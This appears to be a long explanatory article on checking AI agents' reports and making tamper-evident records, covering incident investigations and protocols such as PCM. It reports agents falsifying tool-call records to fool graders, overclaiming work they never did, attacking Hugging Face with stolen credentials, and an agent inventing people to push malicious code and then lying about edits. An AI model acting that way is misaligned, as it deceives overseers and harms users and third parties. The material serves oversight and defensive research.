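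Passing a hidden test is still weak evidence about cases that the test leaves out. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the agent's function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, it will be right about 2000 and 2024 but wrong about 2100, 2200 and 2300, which is three errors in every 400 years. A test of 20 years picked at random would find no errors about 86% of the time (0.9925²⁰). The developer could instead test all 400 years in a fraction of a second, but most programs have far too many possible inputs for that.

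*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the term "proxy" for a check that a wrong answer could also pass. It tells a verifying agent to use the finished product as its user would, for instance by running the actual command or opening the actual page, and to watch the result. It also warns the verifier against repeating the first agent's mistake. For example, if both agents believe that every fourth year is a leap year, the second will write tests that the first agent's faulty function passes.

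A proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument, and a fluent explanation can't make a faulty proof pass. Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, an exact statement of what the software should do.

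The kernel checks only the statement as written. If the specification gives February 29 days in every year divisible by 4, Lean can accept a valid proof that the faulty function meets it. Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. Lean also lets authors add their own assumptions and leave gaps with the placeholder "sorry", though it warns about these gaps and can list every assumption behind a theorem.

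The reader therefore has to check only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions instead of the whole proof. This is usually much less work, but if the agent also wrote the statement, someone has to compare it with what the user asked for.

### Claims that leave no trace in the result

A report can be false even when the result is correct. The agent did not rerun the tests, so its statement that it did is false even if the leap-year function passes every test the developer runs.

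An end-state check cannot test the claim "I read every file", because reading a file normally leaves its contents unchanged. The monitor in the module-shadowing study could not have tested it either, because it recorded changes to files but not reads.

The log can provide better evidence because it records which files the agent opened and how much of their text was returned. But the agent's claim must be precise enough to compare with the log. In OverclaimBench, one agent said it had "cross-checked" 240 files but had never opened 219 of them. Smyth and colleagues classed this as an omission because the agent had not directly claimed to have read the files in full.

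The same limits apply to a claim that the agent tried two other repairs before choosing this one, or that it did not look at customers' private messages. Trying other repairs or reading messages may leave no trace in the final files, but a complete log can support or refute either claim.

Even a complete log cannot confirm a claim about an internal process, such as checking a proof line by line. It can show only that the text of the proof entered the model's context. A reader who needs more assurance can ask for something they can test separately, such as a version of the proof that Lean accepts.

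## Can the transcript itself be trusted?

Anyone who checks a report against a transcript is trusting the transcript. An archivist would ask who wrote it, whether any of it is missing, who has held it, and who selected it from a larger collection.

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception, which according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes erasing evidence. Twenty-five cases involved some overreach and some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring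 could have caught all 44 cases.

This is reassuring about those 44 cases, but an agent that erased its traces completely would probably not be in the catalogue. Suppose agents erase the evidence in 10% of incidents, 95% of those incidents stay secret, and people discover all the rest. Then only about one in 180 discovered incidents would involve erasure, and a list of 44 would have a 78% chance of including no such case.

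Most of the cases were also ones that companies had chosen to disclose. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 came from METR's own tests, which had produced more than 100 examples of cheating. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

### Records that agents wanted to change

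A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill that included many impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the belief gave agents a reason to tamper with the transcripts. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts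 the investigators examined, agents had falsified some records of tool calls.

All the false entries found were small tests and easy to spot. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because an earlier search for deception missed the falsification, and a later search dedicated to it still missed at least one known case.

If an agent expects to be judged by a harness's log and finds a way to affect what goes into it, the log loses the impartiality that Hilary Jenkinson valued in archives.

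### Tracing 100 messages

Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some lost recent entries when the system reset the agent's container, the closed environment in which it worked. Others stopped early.

The investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by comparing them with a copy of the message board that OpenAI had provided, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for another six. It could not trace the last one.

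The partial matches helped explain the gaps. In three cases, the transcript ended between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message appeared. Two other messages came from one agent that had lost part of its record in a reset. It later wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With 93 exact matches in a sample of 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the sample can't support much more precision. A separate estimate put the activity lost to resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with these figures.

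This is a good check because different software made the two records. The harness recorded the tool call, while the package server stored the message that the call created. To hide a message, an agent would have had to remove it from both records.

The comparison also helped establish who wrote each message. Agents could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. At first the investigators did not know whether each name belonged to a single agent. With more transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer and found that the names were usually consistent.

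But a match shows only that an agent posted a message. The message may still be false, and so may the tool results recorded around it. The sample also could not include agents that never used the board. Some board users also shared files through outside services, and the copy of the board did not include those files.

Some agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board itself, though the investigators saw no attempt succeed. By the time OpenAI made the copy of the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators had no transcripts from the days just before the copy. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

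### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. Without those timestamps, it is hard to tell whether an agent discovered a technique or copied it from another agent. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for points where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the steps between two such points evenly:

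estimated time of step k = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times and n is the number of steps from one to the other. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 40 steps later, 14:20, the tenth step gets the time 14:05. The estimate will be wrong if one of the steps took 15 minutes and the others a few seconds each.

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the method works best where there are many of them.

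The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They thought they knew ten of the times, and were right to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and were right to within a few minutes. This was a better test in one respect, because the exact times had not been used in the reconstruction. But ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of the bad ones 35% of the time.

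OpenAI later published its own timeline. In both accounts, an agent found Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, and agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 the next day. The accounts may not be independent, since the investigators took some technical details from company timelines. However, METR mentions two working credentials that the agent found on 10 July, while OpenAI lists 14.

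### Evidence from the company under investigation

OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the copy of the board and the 20 exact times. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July and so excluded later break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package server, and had to take OpenAI's word that they weren't missing any critical steps from the preceding days.

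The way OpenAI selected the transcripts made a large difference.

| Set of transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| First set, about 285 | It searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face | Roughly 30% of the activity in the attack |
| Later set, 1,196, with some overlap | It searched for the board's location in ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July | Together with the first set, a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |

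The first search sounds reasonable, and a reader could not have known from the 285 transcripts how much was missing. The investigators discovered the problem when they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack and could find the writers of only three. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and confirmed that the set of transcripts was far from complete.

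The later search was simpler and easier to assess, because its rule did not depend on anyone's idea of what the attack had looked like. It would still miss agents that never mentioned the board. The investigators learned that agents had falsified tool calls only on their third visit, when they had the larger set. A report based on the first two visits would have left this out, even if every transcript behind it had been authentic.

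OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a test that exposed a weakness in its own data, and for inviting the investigators back twice. It said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. However, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their published report, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

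The investigators also disclosed that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

Hugging Face's own records gave a more independent check, and they were consistent with OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after detecting the break-in, and OpenAI's server name had appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. Hugging Face also reported that it shut out the attackers on 13 July, the same day the transcripts show agents losing access.

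The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review such investigations, with access to training data and the ability to run the models. Investigators could not run the main model here because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### Two accounts of the logs

OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on the incident at the same time, and the two seem to disagree about the integrity of the logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR says that agents altered tool outputs in the transcripts it examined.

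Both statements could be true. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the harness had written it, and the investigators found no such case either. Agents did edit some log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a different mechanism recorded. Alternatively, OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different records from those the investigators received. OpenAI's report does not say which explanation is right.

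Even so, most readers would take OpenAI's statement to mean that the tool results in its logs were genuine, which the investigators' evidence contradicts. In Luciana Duranti's terms, an unaltered log of false results is authentic but unreliable. Neither report addresses the other's claims on this point. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

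The two reports agree on most points. Both found that agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders, and found little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. However, the investigators found a few agents that gave malicious code harmless-sounding descriptions when submitting it to Hugging Face.

Both also describe only detected tampering. The investigators found only crude tests. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records without leaving evidence, there should also have been intermediate cases, and they saw none. They also saw no agent announce such a success on the board, although they did not search for this thoroughly. The argument is reasonable, because agents on the board usually shared their discoveries freely. It is weaker for the days after 13 July, when agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems and the investigators had no transcripts.

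### AI analysts with the agents' point of view

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for a small team to read. If each held a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work, and many were several times longer. The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

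These analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described it as a temporary diagnostic. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Neither analyst clearly lied, but someone who read only their summaries would have thought the incident was less serious than it was.

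Using GPT-5.6 Sol for this work created a conflict of interest, because it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. A model from another developer would have avoided this. The investigators saw no analyst lie to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

Such analysts are more trustworthy when they find something than when they find nothing, because a person can check the passage. For example, the investigators had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about the attack. It returned ten, of which only three to six were real. A person could rule out the false alarms by reading ten passages, but would have had to read the rest of the transcripts to find any cases the model missed. One could estimate how many cases the model misses by planting known examples and counting how many it finds.

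METR believes human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but it also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

### An alarm from the network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, during a test of hacking skill that it ran 122 times across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

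They found that the agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it denied wrongdoing and said it had fixed an accidental mistake, when it had replaced the malicious code with a new version.

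Anyone who relied on the agent's public explanation or on the edited page would have been misled. The network monitor recorded traffic as it left the machine, so neither the edits nor what the agent later wrote about its intentions affected that record.

Network records also have limits. The alert showed data leaving in an unusual way, but staff needed the agent's transcript and public activity to understand why. The alert also came late, as the unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

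OpenAI discovered the attack in much the same way. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server, and staff linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. There had been earlier warnings in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

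A monitor reading the agents' transcripts might have raised the alarm sooner. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

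## How can records be made that the agent cannot write?

In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some of the tool results in their own transcripts. A record is safer if a separate program, a recorder, runs the agent's tool calls and writes down the results. The agent should be unable to change the recorder, the files it keeps or the secret key it uses to sign them.

Where the recorder runs matters more than which cryptography it uses. If it runs under the agent's user account, the agent can probably read the signing key and sign false records. A different account is safer, and a different machine is safer still. A machine that belongs to another organisation also protects the record from the people who run the agent. Cryptography lets people who don't trust one another check that nobody has changed the record since it was made.

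### Chaining entries together

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short code, called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always has the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so a developer who keeps the hash of a log can later check whether a copy is unchanged.

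A log grows during a run, so recorders often link its entries in a hash chain. The recorder computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is entry number i, and h(i) is the hash after that entry.

A much simpler function than SHA-256 shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 300. The table applies the function to the leap-year example, starting at the first edit and treating the final report as the last entry. Someone later changes the number of passes in entry two from 46 to 48.

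| Entry | What happened | Number for the entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent changed two lines | 2 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | The tests ran and 46 passed | 46, changed to 48 | 820 | 822 |
| 3 | The agent changed one more line | 1 | 341 | 415 |
| 4 | The agent reported 48 passes | 48 | 665 | 403 |

Every hash from entry two onwards is different, and the chain ends in 403 instead of 665. A developer who had written down only the final hash, 665, would notice the change.

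This function is far too weak for real use. A forger could restore the old ending by also changing entry three to record that the agent edited 927 lines, because 37 × 822 + 927 ends in 341. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a replacement.

A chain gives no protection against someone who can replace every hash, including the one the reader compares it with. Clifford (2026), in *The Testimony Record*, a proposed format for AI systems' records, warns that a hash computed by the system itself can expose tampering by outsiders but proves nothing about the system. Cutting the log short also leaves a valid chain. For example, the first two entries alone form a valid chain that ends in 820. The developer therefore needs to keep the latest hash where a forger can't change it.

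### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature shows who vouches for a record. The recorder keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for a text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. A signature on the last hash of a chain covers every entry before it.

Rahman and Kim's ledger of an agent's safety steps used codes that only someone with the secret key could check, and anyone with that key could also have forged them. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a customer can use the public key to check signatures but not to make them.

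The agent's own signature wouldn't help. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM*, which specifies a message format for agents, that a lying agent with its own key can sign a false report.

The recorder's owner could still rewrite the log after a serious failure and sign it again. An outside timestamp makes this harder. The recorder sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the log. If the owner rewrites the log in June, an honest service won't give the new hash a March timestamp.

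In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta considered how to stop a dishonest timestamping service from backdating records. They proposed that each timestamp include a hash of the one before, so the service couldn't insert a backdated timestamp without changing later ones, which other customers already held. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, because nobody could replace every copy of a newspaper.

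A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. As Clifford notes, it doesn't show that the record is accurate or complete, or that nobody made another version and threw it away. An owner could timestamp three versions of a log and later present the most flattering one. Timestamping the log every few minutes during the run would make this much harder, because the owner would have to prepare the versions without knowing how the run would end.

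### Keys that change

Suppose an intruder breaks into the recorder after entry 500 and steals its key. If the recorder has used one key throughout, the intruder can now change all 500 entries and sign them again. In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect the older entries. After each entry, the recorder computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one:

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

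The intruder finds only k(501). With it, the intruder can forge entries from 501 onwards, but computing k(500) would require reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do. A trusted person who kept k(1) somewhere else can compute every later key and check the whole log.

Whoever holds k(1) must be trustworthy, because they can also forge any entry. An intruder can also delete the last few entries, which makes the log look as if it ended early. To detect that, someone else must know how long the log was.

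### Proving one entry out of a million

Checking entry two of a hash chain requires every later entry. In a log of a million entries that is nearly the whole log, which may include other customers' business. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

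a = H(e1), b = H(e2), c = H(e3), d = H(e4)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

To prove that entry two is in the log, the log's operator supplies the entry and the hashes a and q. The reader computes b from the entry, p from a and b, and the root from p and q, then compares this root with the one the operator signed. The reader can learn the wording of the other three entries only if it is predictable enough to guess and check against a hash.

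A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency. Web browsers rely on certificates to check that a site is the bank or shop it appears to be. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then designed public, append-only logs of certificates, in which operators can add entries but not change or remove them. A site's owner can search these logs for certificates that it never requested. The operator can use a short series of hashes to prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

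A dishonest operator might show one tree to a customer and another to an auditor. Some logs therefore use witnesses, independent parties that sign a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen from that log. If the customer and the auditor both require a signature from the same honest witness, the operator can't satisfy them with conflicting trees. The third copy of a chirograph, which the royal court kept, served a similar purpose.

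| Protection | Who could still change entry two unnoticed |
|---|---|
| A hash chain stored beside the log | Anyone who can edit that folder |
| A hash chain whose latest hash the developer keeps | Someone who can also change the developer's copy of the hash |
| A signature on the latest hash | Someone with the recorder's private key |
| A signature and an outside timestamp | Someone with the private key who makes the change before the timestamp, or who has the timestamping service's help |
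| Keys that change after each entry | Someone who controlled the recorder when it wrote entry two, or who has the starting key |
| A Merkle log with witnesses | The log's operator, before the witnesses sign or with their help afterwards |

### Receipts from the other party

Some of an agent's actions involve another organisation that keeps its own records. If an agent says it paid an invoice, the bank can confirm the amount, the account and the time. If it says it sent code to a shared repository, the repository's host can confirm which version arrived. A receipt is a confirmation of this kind, signed by the system that carried out or received the action. The agent that wrote an unverified flight booking into a calendar could have added a reservation number and the word "confirmed", but not the airline's signature.

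Ghosh describes a 2026 proposal by Juan Figuera, *Notarized Agents*, in which the service an agent uses signs a receipt for each action, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log with witnesses. The owner could then also look for actions the agent left out of its report. This works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

A receipt has to match the claim closely. A bank's message that it has received a payment instruction doesn't show that the money has moved, and a confirmation that the money has moved doesn't show that the invoice was genuine.

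Many actions, such as reading a file or running tests, can take place entirely on the agent's own machine, with no other party involved. For tests, the developer can have a separate build service fetch the finished code and run them. According to Ghosh, SLSA, a set of rules for protecting software from tampering, similarly requires the record of how a program was built to come from the platform that built it, because an attacker may have compromised the individual steps. In the leap-year example, a build service could show whether all 48 tests pass on the final version, but not whether the agent had rerun them.

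### Attestation by hardware

A signature shows which key signed a log, but a customer may also want to know what software was using that key. Some computers have a security chip that can provide evidence of this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds, which makes a hash chain of everything that started.
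3. The customer sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the number and its current value with a private key that is designed never to leave it.
5. The customer compares the value with the one that the approved software should produce.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that the approved recorder started on a machine with a genuine chip. Someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to attack the chip or its memory.

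Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that the software works correctly. If the approved recorder has a flaw that lets an agent replace the output of a command, the recorder's hash will still match. Similarly, an attestation could show that a machine had loaded a particular language model, but not that the model's reports were true.

### Proof-Carrying Messages

In October 2026, Ghosh combined several of these methods in the Proof-Carrying Message protocol (PCM), which is for agents that report to one another. In the main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent says that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a certain website. Ordinary agent protocols may prove which agent sent the message, but the receiver doubts whether that agent is honest.

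PCM works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, the agent asks a separate service, the signer, for permission. The signer records its decision in a Merkle log that the agent can't write to.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent writes to another agent, it attaches the log entries that support its claims, with proofs that they belong to the log. The signer signs the whole message.
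4. The receiver checks the signatures and proofs, which takes about a millisecond and no contact with the signer, and gives each claim one of three results.

| Result | When a claim gets it | Example for "the tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | An entry written by someone other than the agent establishes the claim | The executor ran exactly this test command and it succeeded |
| Unproven | There is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or an entry that may not match | The agent ran the tests itself and reported a pass |
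| Failed | The evidence is forged, doesn't support the claim or contradicts it, or the claim breaks the format's rules | The executor ran the command and it failed |

It is sensible to separate "unproven" from "failed", because an honest agent may have no evidence. The receiver rejects a message if any claim in it fails. If no claim fails but some remain unproven, the receiver should treat those claims as the sender's word.

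PCM accepts only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a certain file. In an early draft of its rules, an agent could give a harmless request the name "refund-81-approved", when the request was only to read a file, ask Alice to approve it, and then truthfully say that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved". The final version requires linked entries that show what she was asked to approve. It also rejects test commands with an added instruction that makes them report success regardless of the result.

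### How PCM performed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Lies of 16 types appeared in 712 of the messages. PCM rejected 626 of these, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). For comparison, Ghosh modelled what a receiver could check under other protocols.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in Google's basic Agent2Agent protocol | 712 |
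| The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| Whether the supporting entries are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed permission for a payment | 504 |
| All three of the checks above | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The comparison supports the main argument, that a receiver needs a rule connecting each claim to an entry the agent didn't write. It is less useful for ranking the protocols, because they have other purposes and Ghosh modeled them from their specifications without running the software.

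The ten accepted lies all cited a success that no longer held. In five, the agent cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, it cited an old version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM accepted every lie of this kind, so the 1.4% figure mostly reflects how few of them the evaluation contained.

PCM fully accepted 69 of the 83 honest messages (83%), so acceptance was about 59 times as likely for an honest message as for a lie. If one lie in five had cited an outdated success, and PCM had accepted those lies and caught all the others, this likelihood ratio would have been only about 4. Accepting outdated successes is a serious weakness for coding work, where agents are known to test one version and deliver another. If the first test run in the leap-year example had passed and the second edit had broken the function,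 PCM would have accepted the claim that the tests passed.

Receivers can reduce the problem by refusing evidence older than the latest change to the code. For a file, they can compare its hash with the one in the claim. Ghosh also plans for the executor to record which version of the code it tested, and for messages to include every entry since the test.

PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh set before the tests. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, and PCM proved 76 of 78 (97.4%). For the two claims it did not prove, the agent had reached a website that answered "not found", and PCM treated that answer as a failure to reach the site. PCM met the other two targets. It marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages.

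These results probably overstate how well the protocol works. Ghosh designed PCM, wrote the lies and ran the tests, all on one computer. In an earlier round, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including 13 that didn't involve outdated success. Six of the 13 cited approval of a smaller or different request, such as using approval of a $5 refund to support a $50 one. Ghosh fixed these flaws and tested again on mostly the same messages, so the final figure is weaker evidence of how PCM would handle lies that nobody has thought of yet. Ghosh also acknowledges that the note setting out the targets has no independent timestamp.

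### Drafts for a common record format

Companies that want to check one another's records need a common format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has published SCITT, a general architecture for putting signed statements in transparency logs. Several people have also submitted formats for AI agents. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF has not endorsed.

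In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an individual draft from February 2026, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele propose a signed record of an agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. They compared eleven sets of rules, including European law and the payment card industry's standard, and found that most require automatic logging, accurate timestamps and protection against tampering. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months.

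*Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of IETF slides, describes a draft record format with separate fields for the agent and for the tool that recorded it, because a signature can't make a false record true. But the field for the recording tool is optional. A record that omits it warrants caution, because the record may not otherwise show whether the agent recorded itself.

Clifford's individual draft from September covers what a system believed, what evidence it had, what it did and who approved it. It lets a system state a belief with no supporting evidence. Clifford argues that a format without this option would push systems to invent evidence.

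The draft also separates facts that a reader can check from the record alone from facts the reader must take on trust. For example, a reader can recompute a hash but can't confirm that an approver's name came from a secure login. Clifford surveyed five systems that take or control actions, all built by other developers. Four didn't record which person had approved an action, and it was unclear whether the fifth did. Clifford has written every known implementation of the format.

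*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an individual draft from July, proposes signed, hash-chained records of agents' actions. Its three verdicts, valid, invalid and unverifiable, are much like PCM's. The records are meant to let an outsider reach the same verdict without trusting the software of the company that runs the agent.

### Lies and gaps in a sound record

All these methods protect a record after someone makes it, so they don't prevent a false record from being signed. If an agent replaces the output of a test before it reaches the recorder, the recorder will sign the false output. Even a recorder that works correctly can keep an accurate but misleading record. Some test programs can be set to select no tests and still report success, and an agent may be able to change those settings in a file. The log would then correctly show a successful run, although no tests ran. Ghosh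 advises receivers to compare the exact command with the ones they accept, but this won't reveal a changed settings file.

A log omits any event that its recorder does not capture. If a command starts a script that opens files, contacts websites and runs other programs, the log may show only the command. An unbroken hash chain shows that nobody removed an entry afterwards, but not that the recorder captured every event. The log can support a claim such as "I did not open the customer database" only if the developer has blocked every route to the database except one that the recorder monitors.

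The recorder may also have been compromised. In PCM, one key signs the log, the messages and the permissions, so anyone who stole it could forge all three. Witnesses would make it harder to forge the log, but they don't sign messages or permissions. Ghosh lists a separate key for messages and permissions as future work.

Finally, whoever holds the only copy of a log can withhold it. If a customer has the hash of entry 500 and the company that runs the agent hands over only 480 entries, the customer can prove that entries are missing but can't find out what they contained. PCM has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the sender chooses which entries to disclose. A second copy solves this if someone else holds it and receives the entries as the run proceeds.

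### Costs and privacy

The cryptography requires little storage or time. A PCM message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times the size of the same message without evidence, so a million such messages would take up about 5 gigabytes. The sender also waits about a second for the log to include its latest entries. The engineering is probably more work, because a company has to run the recorder separately, protect its keys and send every important tool call through it.

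Detailed records also create a privacy problem. An agent's log may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. Even when an agent discloses only a few entries under PCM, the receiver learns which tools the agent used and when, and who approved its requests.

People may have a legal right to have their data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can change. Clifford points out that rewriting the log destroys its value as evidence, while adding a "deleted" note leaves the data in place. One solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the permanent log, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact.

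A plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. Anyone can find a four-digit code from its hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities. PCM therefore adds a long random value, called a salt, before hashing the details of a tool call. Without the salt, nobody can test guesses. The agent can reveal the salt and details for one call while keeping the others hidden, but it can't make them secret again. To erase the details of a call for good, a company would have to delete the text and every copy of the salt.

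### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as assessing job applicants or creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that repairs a date function would usually fall outside both annexes.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

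Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

A 2026 amendment postponed both duties. Under the text published by EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

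The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covered quality management.

It isn't yet clear how detailed the logs must be. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which these records may not show.

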